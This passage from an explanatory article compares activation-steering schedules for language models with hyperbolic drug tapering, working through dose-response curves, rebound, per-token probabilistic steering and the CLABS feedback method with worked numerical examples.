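Early doses also matter more in image generators, but for a different reason. A diffusion model starts from noise and revises the whole picture at every step, setting the layout early and refining the detail later. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, trained fixed vectors to reproduce the improvements that such models gained from reinforcement learning. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors for the first half of the steps produced far more of the improvement than those for the second half.

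A language model never revises a token it has written, so an early dose persists through the text and the cache rather than through a rough layout, as it does in image generation. The image result therefore doesn't support a particular decay schedule for text.

### Why doctors taper drugs

Tapering protects a patient whose body has adapted to a drug. Benzodiazepines such as diazepam calm the nervous system by strengthening the effect of GABA, a chemical that inhibits nerve activity. With long use, the body compensates, possibly by making its receptors respond less to the drug and by strengthening signals that excite nerves. If the patient stops suddenly, the drug no longer offsets these adaptations. *Pharmacological principles for safe benzodiazepine and Z-drug dose reduction* (Horowitz, Lamberson and colleagues, 2026) describes rebound as the return of earlier symptoms at greater intensity.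 Withdrawal can also cause symptoms the patient never had before, including seizures.

The right tapering speed therefore depends on how quickly the adaptations to the drug reverse, which can take months, not on how quickly the drug leaves the body. Horowitz and colleagues advise pausing or reversing the taper if symptoms become severe.

The size of each step depends on the dose-response curve. In *Tapering of SSRI treatment to mitigate withdrawal symptoms* (2019), Horowitz and Taylor examined brain scans of people taking SSRIs, a common group of antidepressants that block the serotonin transporter. They concluded that doses should fall hyperbolically, in smaller and smaller steps, so that the effect on the transporter falls in equal ones. A simple saturating curve shows why. Let

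effect = d/(d + 1)

where d is the dose in multiples of the EC50. Solving for the dose gives d = effect/(1 − effect):

| Effect | Dose | Reduction from the previous dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Equal cuts in the dose cause increasingly large drops in the effect. Lowering the dose from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0 reduces the effect by 0.05, 0.08, 0.17 and 0.5, so the patient loses more than half of the original effect in the last step.

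Real drugs follow similar curves. *The relationship between dose and serotonin transporter occupancy of antidepressants*, a systematic review of 17 studies, found that occupancy levels off at about 80% near the usual minimum dose. Horowitz told The Carlat Report, a publication for psychiatrists, that 2 mg of citalopram affects the transporter about half as much as 20 mg does. For diazepam, Horowitz and colleagues estimate that cutting 12.5 mg at a time from 50 mg lowers receptor occupancy by 6.6, 10.0, 16.7 and 33.6 percentage points. Lowering occupancy in four equal steps would require doses of 50, 24.9, 12.4, 5.0 and 0 mg.

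They also note that an exponential taper closely approximates a hyperbolic one. Cutting the latest dose by 10% at each step lowers diazepam's receptor occupancy by about 2 percentage points. On the curve d/(d + 1), where d is the dose, the log-odds of the effect equal log d. Exponential decay lowers log d at a constant rate, so the effect falls in nearly equal steps through the middle of its range.

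The case for hyperbolic tapering rests more on this reasoning than on trials. The diazepam curve comes from baboons, with doses converted to human equivalents, and no randomised trial has compared linear with hyperbolic tapering.

### What carries over to steering

Any saturating curve requires unequal dose steps for equal steps in effect, but the steps need not shrink towards zero. The curve d/(d + 1) is steepest at zero, so small doses matter most. Many steering curves are sigmoids in the coefficient itself, which are steepest in the middle. With log-odds of −6 + 2α, equal steps in effect need these coefficients:

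| Effect | Dose on the drug curve | Coefficient on the steering curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 3.69 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 3.20 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 2.80 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 2.31 |

The three steps on the steering curve are nearly equal, at 0.49, 0.41 and 0.49, and little effect remains below a coefficient of 2.31. If the coefficient decays exponentially with a time constant of 10 tokens, the direct effect falls from 80% to 20% in under 5 tokens. The same fall takes 28 tokens on the drug curve. A long tail at low coefficients therefore adds little of the target behaviour. At α = 1, the probability of the behaviour is 1.8%, but side effects that grow in proportion to the dose, as in the experiments of Ong and colleagues, are still at 27% of their starting level. A schedule copied from a hyperbolic drug taper would spend most of its length at these low coefficients.

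The withdrawal argument for tapering is even weaker, because ordinary steering does not cause the kind of adaptation that drugs cause. The weights stay fixed, and nothing in the model builds up to oppose the vector. After steering stops, the cache and the text already generated generally still favour the target behaviour, and a self-correction only returns the answer to the original task.

In a rebound, the steered behaviour would fall below its unsteered level after the vector stops being applied. For example, a model steered towards politeness would become ruder than it was before steering. No rebound appears to have been reported, but this is weak evidence against one because the schedule experiments in *One Token Can Be Enough* and by Xie were not designed to detect it. The lasting effect of a prefix on answer formats also suggests that a rebound is less likely.

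Rebound would be more plausible if someone trained the model while the vector was active. Training could then adjust the weights to compensate for the vector, and removing the vector would leave that adjustment unopposed.

A better argument for decay is that the need for steering may fall as the reply grows. In the equation that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, steering and examples in the prompt both add to the log-odds of the behaviour. If sentences the model has already written count as examples, later sentences need less help from the vector. Suppose the log-odds are −6 + 2α + 1.5√N, where N is the number of earlier sentences that show the behaviour, and the operator wants to hold the probability at 88%, which is a log-odds of 2. The coefficient should then be

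α = 4 − 0.75√N

In this invented example, the dose starts at 4, falls to 3.25 after one sentence, 2.5 after four and 1.75 after nine, and reaches zero after about 28. This schedule lowers the dose while keeping the effect constant, but nobody has tested whether a model's own sentences have the same influence as examples in a prompt. Still, the coefficient in Dynamic Activation Composition usually fell sharply after the first few tokens, which fits the idea.

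Sometimes the operator wants the effect itself to fade. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (2025) offers rising, falling and oscillating schedules for a music generator, so that a composer can fade out a note or gradually bring in a chord progression. The music then determines the shape of the schedule, and the operator needs the dose-response curve to convert the desired fade into coefficients.

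### Repeated small doses

A prefix or a fast decay leaves the end of a long reply without direct steering. An alternative is to repeat the dose, though not necessarily at every token. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered each token with probability p to try to reduce toxicity and to elicit fear or sadness in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

In Llama, steering half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering every token. But for the two emotions, steering 70% of the tokens kept only a little over 75% of the effect. In Gemma's toxicity test, perplexity and repetition rose with the share of steered tokens. The best coefficient increased as steering became less frequent, so strength and frequency can partly replace each other.

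These results show that steering every token at full strength is often unnecessary, but they don't show that gaps between doses are useful in themselves. The main comparison kept the coefficient fixed, so steering half of the tokens also halved the average dose. A fair test would compare steering half of the tokens at full strength with steering every token at half strength. The total dose would be the same, but under the quadratic law the half-strength schedule would cause half as much direct loss.

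In the same study, random doses at p = 0.5 increased fear in Llama about twice as much as a 32-token block of steering at the start of the reply did. But in the block method, a single random draw determines whether a reply is steered, so at p = 0.5 about half of the replies received no steering. If fear did not increase in those replies, it increased about as much in the replies that received the block as in the randomly steered ones.

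Feedback can choose the tokens instead of chance. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues fix the share of tokens that a method may steer and compare ways of choosing them. Their main method, CLABS, measures how far each token's activation falls short of a target along the steering direction. It sets the probability of steering to

p(t) = p₀ + κ₁e(t) + κ₂ē(t)

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Here e(t) is the current shortfall in standard deviations, ē(t) is a running average of recent shortfalls, p₀ is a base rate, and κ₁ and κ₂ set how strongly the method reacts to each.

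Suppose p₀ = 0.2, κ₁ = 0.1 and κ₂ = 0.2, and the running average gives the newest token a weight of 0.1. If the preceding tokens were on target, a single token that falls one standard deviation short raises the probability of steering to 0.32. If the shortfall lasts for ten tokens, the probability reaches 0.43. Steering is therefore more likely during a lasting drift than during a brief dip.

The method adds the vector at one layer, and this can affect that layer at later tokens only through the words the model has written. The method is therefore reacting to the text, not just detecting its own earlier additions.

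The researchers tested CLABS and a simpler rule that steers the least aligned tokens, using two models and three target behaviours. When every method steered the same share of tokens, these two changed behaviour more and preserved fluency better than the other ways of choosing tokens. CLABS had its clearest advantage when it could steer only a few tokens, the case that matters most for long replies.

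To analyse the method, Eshraghi and colleagues use a simple model of how alignment s carries over from token to token:

s(t + 1) = φs(t) + (1 − φ)s₀ + g·m(t) + noise

s₀ is the level without steering, m(t) is 1 if token t receives a dose and 0 otherwise, g is the immediate effect of a dose, and φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of any shift that carries over to the next token. This resembles the standard account of repeated drug doses, in which each dose adds to what remains of earlier ones. The half-life of the effect is ln 2/(−ln φ) tokens.

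With φ = 0.9, for example, the half-life is 6.6 tokens. A dose every fifth token keeps the average shift in alignment between 1.6g and 2.4g, but with a dose every twentieth token, the shift falls from 1.1g to 0.15g before the next dose, so the effect nearly disappears. An operator who has measured the half-life could use it to choose the interval between doses, as a doctor does when prescribing tablets.

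In this model, schedules with the same total dose have the same summed effect over a sufficiently long reply, because each unit of dose adds g/(1 − φ) whenever it arrives. The model also rules out a rebound on average, since the shift shrinks towards zero without crossing it. Both results follow from assuming that the response is linear and φ is not negative, so they are not evidence about real models. Feedback can still cause overshoot if κ₁ is too large, because the method then corrects a small shortfall with so much steering that the next tokens go past the target, and the text can swing back and forth. The stability proof therefore limits how strongly the method may react.
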